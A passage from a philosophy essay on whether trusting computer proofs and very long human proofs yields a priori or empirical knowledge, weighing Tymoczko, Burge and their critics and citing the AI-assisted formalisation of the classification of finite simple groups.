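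Hume unintentionally supplied a reason to keep the error rate out of her premises. He argued that anyone who corrects a judgement by estimating her own reliability must then correct the estimate, and then correct that correction, until no belief remains. The corrections need not eliminate the belief, because an estimate of one's reliability can be too low as well as too high, but he was right that they never end. If every conclusion required a premise about the reasoner's reliability, she would have to reason her way to that premise, and that reasoning would require another premise. At some point people must be able to rely on their own reasoning without first having evidence that it is reliable.

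Requiring evidence about a computer creates no such regress, because a person can use her own reasoning to assess that evidence. The parity argument overlooks this difference. Given the difference, someone can demand an empirical premise for trusting computers without demanding one for all reasoning, though this doesn't prove that the premise is needed.

### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

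So far the mathematician has been working alone, but most theorems don't become accepted that way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) describe the usual process in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. A mathematician with a new proof runs into the hall to find somebody to listen. If friends find it believable, the mathematician writes it up and circulates a draft, which referees later read. After publication, other mathematicians put the argument into their own terms, generalise the theorem, and use it in further proofs. If no contradiction turns up, they trust the theorem more.

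This process discards many results. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and that only a tiny fraction are ever understood and believed by any sizeable group. It also describes two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group (an algebraic object that records features of a shape). The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third team got the American answer by a different proof, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider.

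Some of this process is just more people following the reasoning. A reader who restates a proof in her own terms has the same kind of warrant as its discoverer. But an outsider who sided with the Americans because the score was two to one was relying on empirical evidence, and so is someone who trusts a theorem because people have used it for decades without trouble. Most mathematicians rely on both kinds of warrant, for different theorems and often for different parts of the same proof.

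De Millo and his co-authors used their account of mathematics to argue against the formal verification of computer programs. Mathematicians' errors, they wrote, are corrected "not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians." They argued that nobody can really read a formal verification, so people must either believe it blindly or not believe it at all. Their claim about how errors are corrected is no longer true, as the longest human proof shows.

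### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, roughly as every whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which fall into three broad kinds apart from 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

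According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012) dates the official announcement of its completion to 1981. But the proof wasn't quite complete, and filling the last known gap took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004. Even then, no single person had checked the whole proof.

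Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, said in a passage quoted by Detlefsen and Luker that it seems beyond human ability to write an argument of several hundred pages with complete accuracy. He also said group theorists weren't too worried, because so many people were working in the area that every important configuration would come up often enough for somebody to notice it. That may have been a good reason for confidence, but it is a prediction about a community of researchers and doesn't follow from group theory.

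On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the whole classification. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days, following the original human proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that in the process they found a fault in a published argument for an important part of it, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese account of the project, 虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), traces the fault to a false claim in a proof that John Walter published in 1986. The theorem is true, and the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon helped Axiom work around the fault.

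According to the same account, the literature contained 34 serious logical discrepancies. If that figure covers all 15,000 pages, there was about one every 440 pages, and at that rate a 44-page paper would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing one. These errors had survived refereeing and, in Walter's case, forty years of use.

The fault also raises the question of what people knew before October 2026. Anyone whose belief in the classification depended on Walter's argument was relying on an argument that didn't work. If they still knew the theorem, their warrant must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the kind of confidence that Gorenstein described. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, who wrote before the fault came to light, argue that any good account of how people know the classification has to be about mathematicians as a group. That avoids the difficulty that no individual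 had followed the whole proof. But the mathematicians still had to take one another's word for most of it, so their account leaves open whether knowledge that depends on other people's word can be a priori.

### Both empirical, or neither

The parity argument only says that computer proofs and long hand proofs stand or fall together. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

Detlefsen and Luker concluded that both are partly empirical, at least where they involve calculation. Duede and Davey read them as holding that mathematics had, in some sense, always been an empirical discipline. Elsie Cerutti and Philip Davis had said something similar in 1969, after they used a computer to prove an ancient theorem of geometry, the theorem of Pappus. The machine worked through thousands of algebraic terms and printed "DE = 0", which was all they needed. They asked what would follow if the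 program contained a mistake, or if an irritated programmer had simply told the machine to print that line. But people get tired and want particular results to come out, they added, and symbols need physical traces "on paper, in the brain, or elsewhere". They concluded that a proof has much in common with a physical experiment. (Philip Kitcher also holds that mathematical knowledge is empirical, but his reason is a stricter definition of "a priori".)

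In 1981, Margarita Levin objected to treating a computer proof as an experiment, pointing out that people can worry about the accuracy of mathematicians just as they worry about the accuracy of computers. She warned that, by Tymoczko's reasoning, many theorems with traditional proofs might have to count as experiments too. Womack agrees, and adds that we also rely on mathematicians being attentive and on not hallucinating ourselves. Levin imagined the population of China doing the calculations for a proof by hand. If Tymoczko accepts the result as an ordinary proof, he has no reason to reject the computer's version. If he doesn't, his objection is not about computers, and it threatens many traditional proofs as well.

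Levin's argument is good against Tymoczko's claim that computers brought something new into mathematics, but much weaker as a defence of a priori knowledge. A mathematician who accepts a result from a billion strangers hasn't worked it out herself, and her belief depends on their having done their jobs. Relying on a computer's calculations is therefore very similar to relying on other people's, but less like doing the calculations oneself. The classification of finite simple groups was a real, smaller version of Levin's example.

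### Grasping the steps and repairing the errors

Kenny Easwaran's notion of *transferability* helps explain why working through a proof oneself differs from trusting a computer's report. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each step. She doesn't have to rely on the author's honesty or competence. A computer's report that 1,482 configurations are reducible doesn't give her any steps to consider.

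Womack doubts that this makes a difference in kind. She imagines a proof of the four colour theorem that uses only a few axioms and the rule *modus ponens* (from A, and "if A then B", infer B). A person would still need pencil, paper, memory and concentration to get through it. Computers need a working compiler and a power supply, and more can go wrong with them, but she thinks this is only a difference of degree. She is right about what can go wrong, but a person sees at each step that B follows, and nobody sees this when a machine takes the step. It is harder to say that a person sees this when she multiplies by rote, or relies on a result that she proved last year and can no longer reconstruct, so Detlefsen and Luker have a point about those cases.

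Another attempt to break the parity starts from the fact that errors in human proofs are often repairable. Easwaran also asks proofs to be *convertible*, meaning that people could trace a counterexample to the theorem back to the step that failed and perhaps mend the proof. Readers correct many errors before that point, without noticing. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes an earlier project to formalise parts of the classification, which turned up wrong symbols and shifted indices that human readers tend to pass over. So the 63% calculated above overstates the danger, because it is the chance of at least one error, and most errors don't invalidate the theorem.

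But this doesn't clearly separate human proofs from computer proofs. Appel and Haken's proof also contained minor errors, which they corrected in a book in 1989. And the topologists with contradictory results had two human proofs and couldn't find an error in either.

Repairability also doesn't help show that knowledge from long human proofs is a priori. Finding and fixing an error improves a proof, but someone who believes a theorem because any errors in its proof are probably repairable is relying on the track record of such errors, which is empirical evidence.

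## The argument that relying on a computer can be a priori

Tymoczko's argument works only if the computer's reliability is one of a person's reasons for believing the theorem. In the 1990s Tyler Burge denied that it has to be. He agreed that the computer must in fact be reliable, but he thought that people can rely on it without using its reliability as a premise, just as they rely on memory whenever they reason for more than a moment. His argument has four steps:

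1. When someone remembers an earlier result in the course of a proof, memory keeps the result available and adds no premise about memory.
2. When someone understands what another person tells her, perception can play a similar role, so she can learn a theorem from that person and know it a priori.
3. People have a right to believe sources that serve reason in this way, unless something counts against them.
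4. A computer's printout can be such a source.

Burge later gave up the second step, for a reason that also affects the fourth. Duede and Davey nevertheless extend his argument to AI.

### Remembering a lemma

In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) started from Descartes' remarks about memory in long deductions. He set aside the question of certainty and held that what we learn from such a deduction is still a priori.

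Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma (a minor result on the way to a larger one) on Monday and uses it on Thursday. Thursday's written argument would contain the lemma, some further steps and the theorem, but not the premises "I remember proving this lemma" or "My memory is usually right". On Burge's view, memory preserves the lemma along with whatever warrant she had for it on Monday. He calls this *purely preservative* memory. The lemma is therefore still a priori on Thursday if she proved it by reasoning, and still empirical if she got it from a measurement.

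Burge argued that a mathematician who relies on her memory doesn't need a premise about how reliable it is, even though memory sometimes fails. He pointed out that "any reasoning in time must use memory", so if she needed such a premise, every argument would need one, however simple. He didn't deny that people can also use memory as evidence. If the mathematician has lost her notes and argues that she must have proved a lemma because she remembers celebrating afterwards, she is using a premise about the past, and her warrant is empirical.

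Her right to rely on memory in the ordinary case is what Burge calls an *entitlement*, a warrant that doesn't consist of reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person is entitled to rely on an ability only if the ability is reliable when it works properly in normal conditions. So memory has to be reliable, but nobody has to know that it is in order to know a theorem.

### Learning a theorem from someone else

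Burge then argued that a warrant can pass from one person to another through words, much as memory preserves a warrant over time. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Graham (2018) gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick understands her, has no reason to doubt her, and believes it. On Burge's 1993 view, Rick then knows it a priori too, although he has done no mathematics. If Sally had instead told him that housecats are smaller than koalas, his knowledge would have been empirical, because hers was.

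Burge thought this was common. "Most of us knew the Pythagorean theorem at some stage in this manner," he wrote.

Rick's right to believe Sally comes from what Burge calls the *Acceptance Principle*, that people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true if they can understand it and have no stronger reasons not to. Burge argued that intelligible speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present truths, other things equal. His argument doesn't rely on statistics about how often people tell the truth.

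Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, distinguishes three claims that Burge made: that the principle is true, that it has its basis in reason alone, and that some of the beliefs people form by following it are themselves a priori. One can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Graham accepts the principle but thinks that Burge's attempt to base it on reason alone falls short. Even a principle that we know a priori can lead to empirical beliefs. Some philosophers hold that we know by reason alone that we may trust our senses, but nobody concludes that we know a priori that there is an apple on the table.

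Burge supported the last claim with his view that perceiving words only makes understanding possible. On this view, Rick hears sounds, but he doesn't hear their meaning or the fact that someone is asserting it. The sounds trigger his understanding, as a diagram can trigger a geometrical insight. Burge restricted this to sentences a listener can understand without looking around, such as "2 is a prime number" but not "That is brand new" said while pointing at a desk. He also imagined creatures whose assertions pass directly into one another's brains. They could understand and believe one another without using their senses, which suggested to him that the senses don't supply the warrant in our case either.

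### From colleagues to printouts

Burge applied this account to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He generalised the Acceptance Principle to the claim that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". These resources are whatever people use to reason, including memory and other people's words. He thought that they also include the output of Appel and Haken's program, and that people therefore have an a priori entitlement to accept the printouts as true. The entitlement is only *prima facie*, since a defeater can remove it.

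Appel and Haken's program did only what people could in principle do by reasoning. A thermometer isn't a resource of this kind, because reasoning alone can't tell a person how warm the room is.

Relying on a device isn't a priori just because the answer is mathematical. Galileo compared the area under a cycloid (the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel) with the area of the wheel by cutting both shapes out of metal and weighing them. His question was mathematical, but he used the scales as an empirical instrument, like a thermometer. If relying on a computer is different, it must be because the computer goes through the steps of a calculation that would prove the result, while the scales only register a weight.

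It is less clear how far the view extends to other machines. Taken literally, the Acceptance Principle requires only an intelligible message, so it seems to cover any program that prints clear sentences, even one whose workings nobody understands. But Burge's argument for the principle depends on the words having a rational source. The designers of the four colour program might count as that source, since they understood what it was doing and why this would settle the question. Duede and Davey therefore limit the view to transparent programs.

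### One lemma on both accounts

Suppose Nora, a number theorist, wants to show that every odd number from 7 to 1,000,003 is the sum of three primes. If she subtracts 3, which is prime, from any of these numbers, she gets an even number between 4 and 1,000,000. So all she needs is the lemma that every even number in that range is the sum of two primes. She writes a short program that goes through the 499,999 even numbers and looks for two primes that add up to each. For 100, for example, it finds 3 and 97. When it finishes, it prints "No exceptions".

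On Tymoczko's account, Nora's full argument is:

1. The program printed "No exceptions".
2. Carefully written and properly run programs give true outputs.
3. So the lemma is true.
4. Every odd number from 7 to 1,000,003 is 3 more than an even number that the lemma covers.
5. So every such odd number is the sum of three primes.

The first two lines are empirical, so the conclusion is too. On Burge's account, however, the argument begins with the lemma itself, followed by lines 4 and 5. The first two lines may be true, and Nora may believe them, but they describe how she got the lemma and aren't steps in her reasoning. A properly working machine is an enabling condition, like a properly working memory.

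Suppose Nora learns that the computer had a faulty chip. Both accounts imply that she should stop relying on the lemma. Tymoczko would say she has lost a premise, and Burge would say she has acquired a defeater. Cases of malfunction, which people often bring up in this debate, therefore can't settle which account is right.

If someone has never considered whether computers are reliable, their argument has a gap on Tymoczko's account but need not have one on Burge's. Most people who multiply on a phone have probably never considered the question, and it would be harsh to say that they don't know the answers they get. This slightly favours Burge. Tymoczko could reply that these people already believe the phone is reliable, as their surprise when it gives a wrong answer shows.

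### Is a default right enough for knowledge?

Burge held that an entitlement to believe what one reads, unless there is reason not to, isn't enough for knowing a difficult theorem. He wrote that the listener's own warrant is "insufficient by itself to underwrite knowledge". If Sally was only guessing that 65,537 is prime, Rick may still be reasonable in believing her, but he doesn't know it. When he does know it, this is partly because of Sally's reasons, which he doesn't have. Graham stresses that Sally's proof is part of a good route to the truth that begins with her and ends with Rick, and that the proof itself doesn't enter Rick's mind.

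This is a good answer when the source is a mathematician. A hard theorem has a hard proof, and the listener's modest entitlement only has to connect her to it. The answer is harder to apply to Nora, because nobody knew her lemma before the program printed its message. Burge at first required somebody in the chain to have the knowledge, but later held that it is enough for the chain as a whole to provide an adequate warrant. In Nora's case, the calculation would have to provide most of that warrant. Its contribution is a priori if we regard the program's run as reasoning carried out by a machine, but looks empirical if we regard the run as a physical process that usually ends in the right message. Extending the argument from colleagues to computers therefore depends on treating the run as reasoning. That is fairly plausible for Nora's program, since she could take any one of its steps herself,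 but Tymoczko would hardly accept it as a starting point.

Under the Acceptance Principle, the default right also lapses when there are stronger reasons for doubt. Mathematicians have such a reason whenever someone announces a proof of a famous conjecture, because most of these announcements have been wrong. Someone who overcomes this doubt by looking at how experts have tested the proof has an empirical warrant, like the listener who caught Professor Y lying.

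Malmgren thinks that for adults the default right lapses much more generally. Children may simply believe what people tell them, but adults know that speakers can be insincere or mistaken, so they have to consider whether a particular speaker is likely to be right. Burge had briefly considered the idea that nobody over the age of eleven can have a priori knowledge from testimony, but called it hyperbolic and questioned it.

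The general objection, that merely knowing a source can fail removes the right to rely on it, is too strong. It would also rule out relying on memory in a proof, because adults know that memory can fail. More specific doubts can remove that right, even for memory. For example, a mathematician who seems to remember proving the Riemann hypothesis should check her notes before relying on that memory.

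### Clocks and computers

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith compare Ben being told by Mary that it is three o'clock with Ben learning this from a clock. In both cases he perceives a conventional sign and forms the belief without consciously reasoning about whether the source is reliable. If hearing Mary only triggers his understanding, it is hard to see why seeing the clock should do more. But if clocks give a priori knowledge, thermometers and compasses should too, and perhaps even the electron microscope that shows a biologist the structure of a virus. If "a priori" covered all of these cases, the term would no longer have its usual meaning.

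Burge said that the connection between words and what they are about "involves a mind". Christensen and Kornblith answered that minds belong to the same causal order as clocks, so a mind's involvement does not change the role of perception. Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, perception, and memory*, replied that a mind does make a difference, because seeming to understand an assertion is a sign that somebody has reasons for it and is committed to its truth.

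That distinguishes Mary from the clock, but a computer could be classed with either. It prints sentences, as a person might, but nobody has reasons for the lemma until Nora's program has reported it. Nora can vouch for her method in advance, much as a clockmaker can vouch for a clock. If her computer differs from a clock in an important way, I think it must be the same way that a computer differs from Galileo's scales. The program goes through steps that would prove the lemma, whereas no steps inside a clock would prove that it is three o'clock.

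This objection doesn't count against memory. When the mathematician uses Monday's lemma on Thursday, she has the lemma itself in mind and isn't reading a sign that it is true.

### How human memory works

Christensen and Kornblith also attack the first step of Burge's argument. They describe Annie, who remembers the Pythagorean theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, or heard the theorem from a fellow student after wondering whether he was lying. If remembering the theorem is enough to make her knowledge a priori, then her remembered belief that George Washington was President should be a priori too. If whether her knowledge is a priori depends instead on how she learned the theorem, two people with the same memories and reasons today could have different kinds of knowledge because of something that happened twenty years ago.

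Burge can accept this second option, since he holds that memory preserves whatever kind of warrant a person started with. Some philosophers will dislike it because they think a person's warrant should depend only on what is in her mind now. But the consequence isn't absurd. Whether a banknote is genuine also depends on where it came from, and two notes can look exactly alike.

A more serious problem is that, according to the psychology that Christensen and Kornblith cite, people partly reconstruct what they remember, and their other beliefs influence what they retain. In their example, Sophie and Sam both learned, for good reasons, that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and both have forgotten those reasons. Sophie still remembers the fact only because it fits with other things she knows from an excellent course on the Vikings, while Sam remembers it only because it fits with the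 claims of a crackpot book. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's isn't. They conclude that the beliefs that sustain a memory contribute to its warrant, so a memory sustained by empirical beliefs has an empirical warrant.

If Christensen and Kornblith are right, much ordinary mathematics is partly empirical. A mathematician may remember a lemma because she knows who proved it, or because she once heard a memorable lecture about it. They accept this consequence and suggest that much less may be a priori than philosophers have supposed, though they don't claim that every remembered result depends on empirical beliefs.

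Their conclusion depends heavily on the verdict about Sam. He learned the fact properly and has remembered it correctly, and it isn't obvious that he loses his warrant because he also remembers foolish things. The objection is also an odd one for a critic of computers to use. Christensen and Kornblith deny that human memory works like an archive, but a computer's memory roughly does, since it normally returns the number it stored whatever else is on the disk. So if the objection succeeds, it counts more against proofs that people remember than against the calculations in Nora's program.

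### What a listener has to know

Malmgren objects mainly to the second step, and she intends her objection not to apply to memory. She asks what Rick's understanding entitles him to believe. If it entitles him to believe that Sally said 65,537 is prime, he surely knows this empirically, because he heard her. Burge sometimes suggested that it entitles him to the weaker belief that *somebody* has asserted it. But it is a contingent fact that anybody has, and Malmgren can't see how Rick could know it without relying on his knowledge that a particular person did.

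She also considers how people answer when asked how they know something. If John tells her that it is raining and someone asks what justifies her belief, she will answer that John said so. If John shows her a proof and someone asks what justifies her belief in the theorem, she will start going through the proof. So John's having said it seems to be part of her reason in the first case but not in the second. If John's statement only caused her belief about the rain, testimony would resemble a strange example from the philosophy of action. Someone knows that there are seven boys in a room, and a hypnotist arranges that his next belief, whatever it is, will make him believe that there are twelve children there. His next belief happens to be that there are five girls in the room. That belief is a good reason for the conclusion, but it isn't *his* reason. It would be surprising if we usually learned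 from other people in this way.

Malmgren thinks that adults learn from testimony by inferring the best explanation of what they hear. When John says that it is raining, for example, a listener infers that he says so because he believes it, and that he believes it because it is true. Nora can similarly infer that her program printed "No exceptions" because it found none, and that it found none because there are none. This inference relies on the assumption that the program works as it should, which is more or less Tymoczko's reliability premise.

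Graham replies that Malmgren has overlooked the possibility that Rick knows through understanding that somebody has asserted that 65,537 is prime, and through sight and hearing that it was Sally. He doesn't need the second piece of knowledge to have the first. This seems a fair defence of what Burge meant, but it doesn't help Nora much. If she found her lemma written on a slip of paper in the corridor, she would understand that somebody had presented it as true, but she still wouldn't use it in a proof. The printout is valuable because it came from her program, and she knows that by observation. Graham allows that knowing the source can bring in additional warrants, but for a lemma of this kind they seem to provide nearly all the justification.

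Malmgren gives two reasons why remembering is different. First, people know what they remember by introspection, which doesn't count as sense experience on Burge's definition. Second, and more convincingly, people who use an earlier result in a proof usually rely on the result itself, not on any belief about what they remember.

Malmgren's objection does apply to written notes, however. If a mathematician has forgotten Monday's work and finds "Lemma 2: proved" in her notebook, she is in much the same position as Rick, with her past self as the speaker. She can reread the proof and recover her a priori warrant, or she can trust the note. Mathematicians often trust such notes in long proofs, so the objection applies to more of ordinary mathematics than Malmgren's remarks about memory suggest.

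### Testing the program

People usually test a program before relying on it, although nobody has to pass a test before relying on memory in a proof. Nora would probably first run hers on the even numbers up to 50 and compare the results with her own. She might find and correct a mistake, such as treating 1 as a prime, which would let the program accept 1 + 3 for the number 4. Appel and Haken's program was also checked. People plausibly trust such programs because of the tests, and tests are ordinary experience.

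Duede and Davey reply that testing establishes that a machine can do our reasoning for us, and that the warrant then comes from the reasoning. They are certainly right about some of what testing does. When Nora removes the mistake about 1, she improves the program, but the improvement needn't be one of her reasons for believing the lemma, just as a good night's sleep can improve her own reasoning without being a reason to believe its conclusion.

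But tests also provide evidence. Suppose Nora learns that her assistant made up the test results. The program has not changed, but she should trust it less, because new programs very often contain mistakes and she no longer has grounds for thinking hers is an exception. Any experienced programmer would have had this doubt, and Nora relied on the test results to answer it. If a person needs evidence to answer a doubt, her warrant is at least partly empirical.

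Burge could still say that Nora has both a priori and empirical warrant, since he thinks a belief can have both at once. But the a priori warrant probably isn't enough on its own for a program that nobody has tested. She could instead prove that her program is correct. That would answer the doubt by reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the machine ran the program properly.

Testing thus raises a stronger objection to Burge's view of computers than perception does, and the objection doesn't apply to memory in ordinary proofs. People learn from experience how good their memories are, but they must already rely on memory to learn this.

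### Burge's change of mind

By 2011 Burge had concluded that knowledge from testimony is always empirical after all. In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers, Endre Begby quotes him admitting that his earlier view was "clearly counter-intuitive" and that he "was never comfortable with" it. He had gone along with it because he couldn't see what was wrong with it, even after considering the objections.

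He came to think the argument fails because a listener has to perceive correctly what the speaker said, which is a fact about the world outside her. If Rick mishears 65,537 as 65,527, he ends up believing something false, since 65,527 is 7 × 9,361. Perceiving well is therefore part of the ability that gives Rick his warrant. The comparison with diagrams fails because a mathematician who misreads a diagram, and happens to think of a sound proof as a result, still has her warrant, which comes from understanding the proof. The comparison with memory fails too, because a listener has to form a new belief about what someone has said, whereas memory only preserves an old belief. The example of creatures who communicate directly from brain to brain shows only that those creatures could learn from one another a priori.

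Begby complains that Burge presented this as a new point although Malmgren had explored it in detail in 2006. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy maintains that none of Burge's critics had found the specific mistake that led him to change his mind. According to the encyclopedia, Burge had observed that a listener's warrant can survive when she misperceives an utterance, and had wrongly inferred that the warrant doesn't depend on perception. He later realised that it survives only because we presume so strongly that our perception is reliable. Begby and the encyclopedia may both be right, since Malmgren had reached the conclusion by a different argument.

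The same reasoning applies to printouts. Nora has to see that the message reads "No exceptions" and not "No. of exceptions: 1", so on Burge's later view her knowledge of the lemma is empirical. But he called the empirical element in testimony slight and such warrants "barely empirical". This element comes from reading the message and would be there even if a colleague had done the whole calculation by hand and sent Nora a letter, so it isn't the one Tymoczko had in mind. Burge kept his view that people can rely on memory, and on one another, without a premise about reliability. His retraction therefore supports Tymoczko's conclusion but not Tymoczko's argument for it.

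## How the answer depends on what a priori means

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what justifies people in trusting a computer. Some philosophers would call Nora's knowledge of her lemma empirical without taking either side, because they have a stricter idea of what "a priori" means. Others doubt that it matters much which word we use. Three beliefs are enough to show how the definitions differ:

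- A student has just read a short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. (Any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and they add up to 2(a + b + 1).)
- A mathematician believes a theorem because she has spent three months checking a 200-page proof of it by hand.
- Nora believes that every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes because her program printed "No exceptions".

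### BonJour: insight into why something must be true

A review of Laurence BonJour's 1998 book *In Defense of Pure Reason* says rationalists credit people with an irreducible "rational insight" into the nature of reality. More moderate philosophers try to explain a priori knowledge by what people know about meanings and concepts. BonJour, a rationalist, holds that someone has an a priori warrant when she thinks a claim through and grasps that it has to be true. The student does this when she notices that each odd number leaves one over and that the two leftover ones make a pair. If Nora's program had listed a pair of primes for each even number, she could in principle have gone through all 499,999 sums and seen that they were right. But she can't see from the words "No exceptions" that the claim has to be true, so on this account her knowledge is empirical.

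BonJour thinks we could know very little without a priori reasons. His argument, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, starts from the fact that many of our beliefs go beyond what we directly experience. To get from experience to such a belief, we need a reason to accept that if our experience is like this, then the belief is true. Nobody directly experiences the truth of that conditional, so the reason for it must be a priori. For example, Nora needs to believe that if a tested program prints "No exceptions", there probably are none. She can support this with her test results, but then she needs another conditional to connect those tests with today's run. So BonJour would find some a priori reasoning even in her trust in the computer, though the trust as a whole remains empirical.

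The long proof is harder to classify. BonJour allows that a chain of derivations can give a person derivative a priori reasons. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as excluding memory as a basis for a priori knowledge, and nobody can follow a 200-page proof without memory. The two positions are consistent only if memory preserves earlier insights without serving as evidence for them, as Burge thought it does.

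Roderick Chisholm was stricter in 1977. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* quotes him as holding that someone who has to rely on memory during a proof may have "demonstrative knowledge" in a broad sense, but has no a priori demonstration. The paper argues that internalists, who think that a justified person must have access to her reasons, must accept this answer. After three months, the mathematician can't recall the whole proof. She can say that she seems to remember checking every step, and that she wouldn't seem to remember this unless she had done it, but she doesn't know either a priori. Even the student loses her a priori justification once she forgets the short proof. The paper treats this as a serious problem for internalism, which seems fair, since few people would say that mathematicians' knowledge changes in kind every time they forget a proof.

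A reviewer of Philip Kitcher's book on mathematical knowledge in The New York Review of Books raises a different objection, that theories of insight leave out "the dreary facts of mathematical life", such as relying on colleagues who checked earlier results. The reviewer adds that crosswords and thrillers also give people the feeling of a key turning in a lock. BonJour can reply that insight is more than a feeling, but he still has to explain how a person tells the two apart.

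### Kitcher: a warrant that no experience could upset

Kant wrote that a priori knowledge is "absolutely independent of all experience", and Kitcher reads "all" strictly. He starts from the process that produced a belief because, as Womack explains, a person can believe a necessary truth for a bad reason. For example, someone who believes the Pythagorean theorem because she dreamt it doesn't know it.

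Kitcher first published his definition in a 1980 paper, which lecture notes from UC Davis take students through, and used it again in his 1984 book *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge*. He calls the whole course of a person's experience up to some time her *life*. A process gives her an a priori warrant for a belief if the following would hold in every life she could have had that gave her the concepts she needs:

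- A process of that kind could still have produced the belief.
- If it had, it would have justified the belief.
- If it had, the belief would have been true.

Relying on a computer fails all these conditions. Nora could have learned what primes are without having access to a computer. If she had read on the morning of the run that her machine had a faulty chip, the printout wouldn't have justified her belief. And people who rely on computers sometimes form false beliefs. We could avoid this last failure by counting only correct runs of correct programs as the relevant kind of process, but the other two failures would remain.

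The long proof fails in much the same way. The mathematician could have lived without paper, or a colleague she trusted could have told her that page 140 contained a mistake. Kitcher doubts that even the short proof gives a priori knowledge. He argues that experts would undermine an intuitive mathematical belief if they insisted it was mistaken. If he is right, no proof gives a priori knowledge, because every proof starts from something its readers accept without proof. Kitcher revised his account in 2000 but still denied that mathematical knowledge is a priori.

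In *Kitcher, Mathematical Intuition, and Experience* (2007), Mark McEvoy replies that the argument doesn't affect intuition understood as just one part of our ordinary ability to reason. Womack distinguishes experiences that give someone a reason to doubt a theorem from experiences that only undermine her confidence. She uses Solomon Asch's work on conformity, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others in the room unanimously give a wrong answer. About three-quarters of them went along with the group at least once. They had lost confidence, but the lines looked the same as before. Disagreement among real experts is not quite like this, because experts are often right, so their disagreement is a reason to look again.

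Kitcher defends his strictness by arguing that if a different experience would have removed someone's warrant, the warrant depends partly on the experience she actually had. In a sense it does, just as a bridge depends on there not having been an earthquake, but an engineer explaining what holds the bridge up would talk about the piers and cables. Another problem with the strictness is that we learn very little about computers from Kitcher's verdict on Nora, because his definition makes nearly everybody's knowledge of mathematics empirical, including hers. Womack goes further and argues that on Kitcher's view some correct proofs may not give any knowledge at all.

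### Burge and Boghossian: where the warrant comes from

Burge's definition is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that a warrant's force not come from sense experience. According to Begby, Burge thinks philosophers have demanded too much by requiring people to be able to cite reasons, since this would leave young children and animals with no knowledge.

On this definition, the short proof and the long proof both give a priori knowledge, provided the mathematician relies on the steps themselves and not on a record of having checked them. Burge said the same about computer proofs in 1998, though by his later reasoning Nora's knowledge is slightly empirical because she has to read the printout. Kai-Yee Wong outlines an account on which knowledge from computers and from testimony can be a priori.

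Begby concludes from Burge's change of mind that classifying such mixed cases any further is "futile and beside the point". That seems too quick, because if Nora's belief rests partly on her own reasoning and partly on a machine, knowing which part rests on which lets her identify what to recheck when a doubt comes up.

*Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori* (Boghossian 2020) draws the distinction by listing sources of justification. Beliefs are a posteriori when sense experience, introspection or memories of particular events justify them. They are a priori when the justification comes from intuition, understanding, reflection or imagination that empirical facts don't constrain. Boghossian defends using a list in an earlier reply to Williamson, *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction* (2020). He admits that nobody has yet found a principle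 that draws the line correctly, but notes that people sort new examples in the same way without consulting one another. For example, everyone can tell that "It's sunny" and "If it's sunny, then it's sunny" belong on different sides.

Boghossian, like Burge, holds that working through a long proof gives a priori knowledge. On his view, someone who accepts any part of a proof on authority knows the theorem partly by testimony, and so a posteriori. He doesn't discuss computers here, but Nora hasn't worked through the 499,999 cases, so she presumably counts as accepting the proof on authority.

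Boghossian also gives a warning relevant to the argument for trusting transparent programs. Duede and Davey say that Appel and Haken inferred the four colour theorem from the reasoning their computer did, not from any claim about the computer. If so, the calculation is the justification, and the printout only gives access to it. The same could be said of geologists, who believe that an asteroid hit the Earth millions of years ago because certain sediments contain certain clusters of carbon atoms. If the sediments are the justification, and looking at them only gives access to it, then knowledge of the asteroid is a priori too. Boghossian concludes that only mental states, such as seeing the sediments or grasping a step, can justify a belief. Duede and Davey could answer that reasoning might have established the result of the calculation but could never have established what is in the sediments,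 though Appel and Haken still learned that result by looking at output.

The table puts the verdicts side by side.

| Account | What makes a warrant a priori | Short proof, just read | Long proof, checked by hand | Theorem from a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonJour | Insight that the claim must be true, or a chain of such insights | A priori | A priori, if memory only preserves the insights | Empirical |
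| Chisholm | A demonstration that doesn't rely on memory | A priori | Not a priori | Not a priori |
| Kitcher | A process that would justify the belief in any life | Not a priori | Not a priori | Not a priori |
| Burge | No force from sense experience | A priori | A priori | A priori in 1998, slightly empirical by his later reasoning |
| Boghossian | Intuition, understanding or reflection | A priori | A priori, if she takes nothing on authority | Empirical |

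### Quine's web of beliefs

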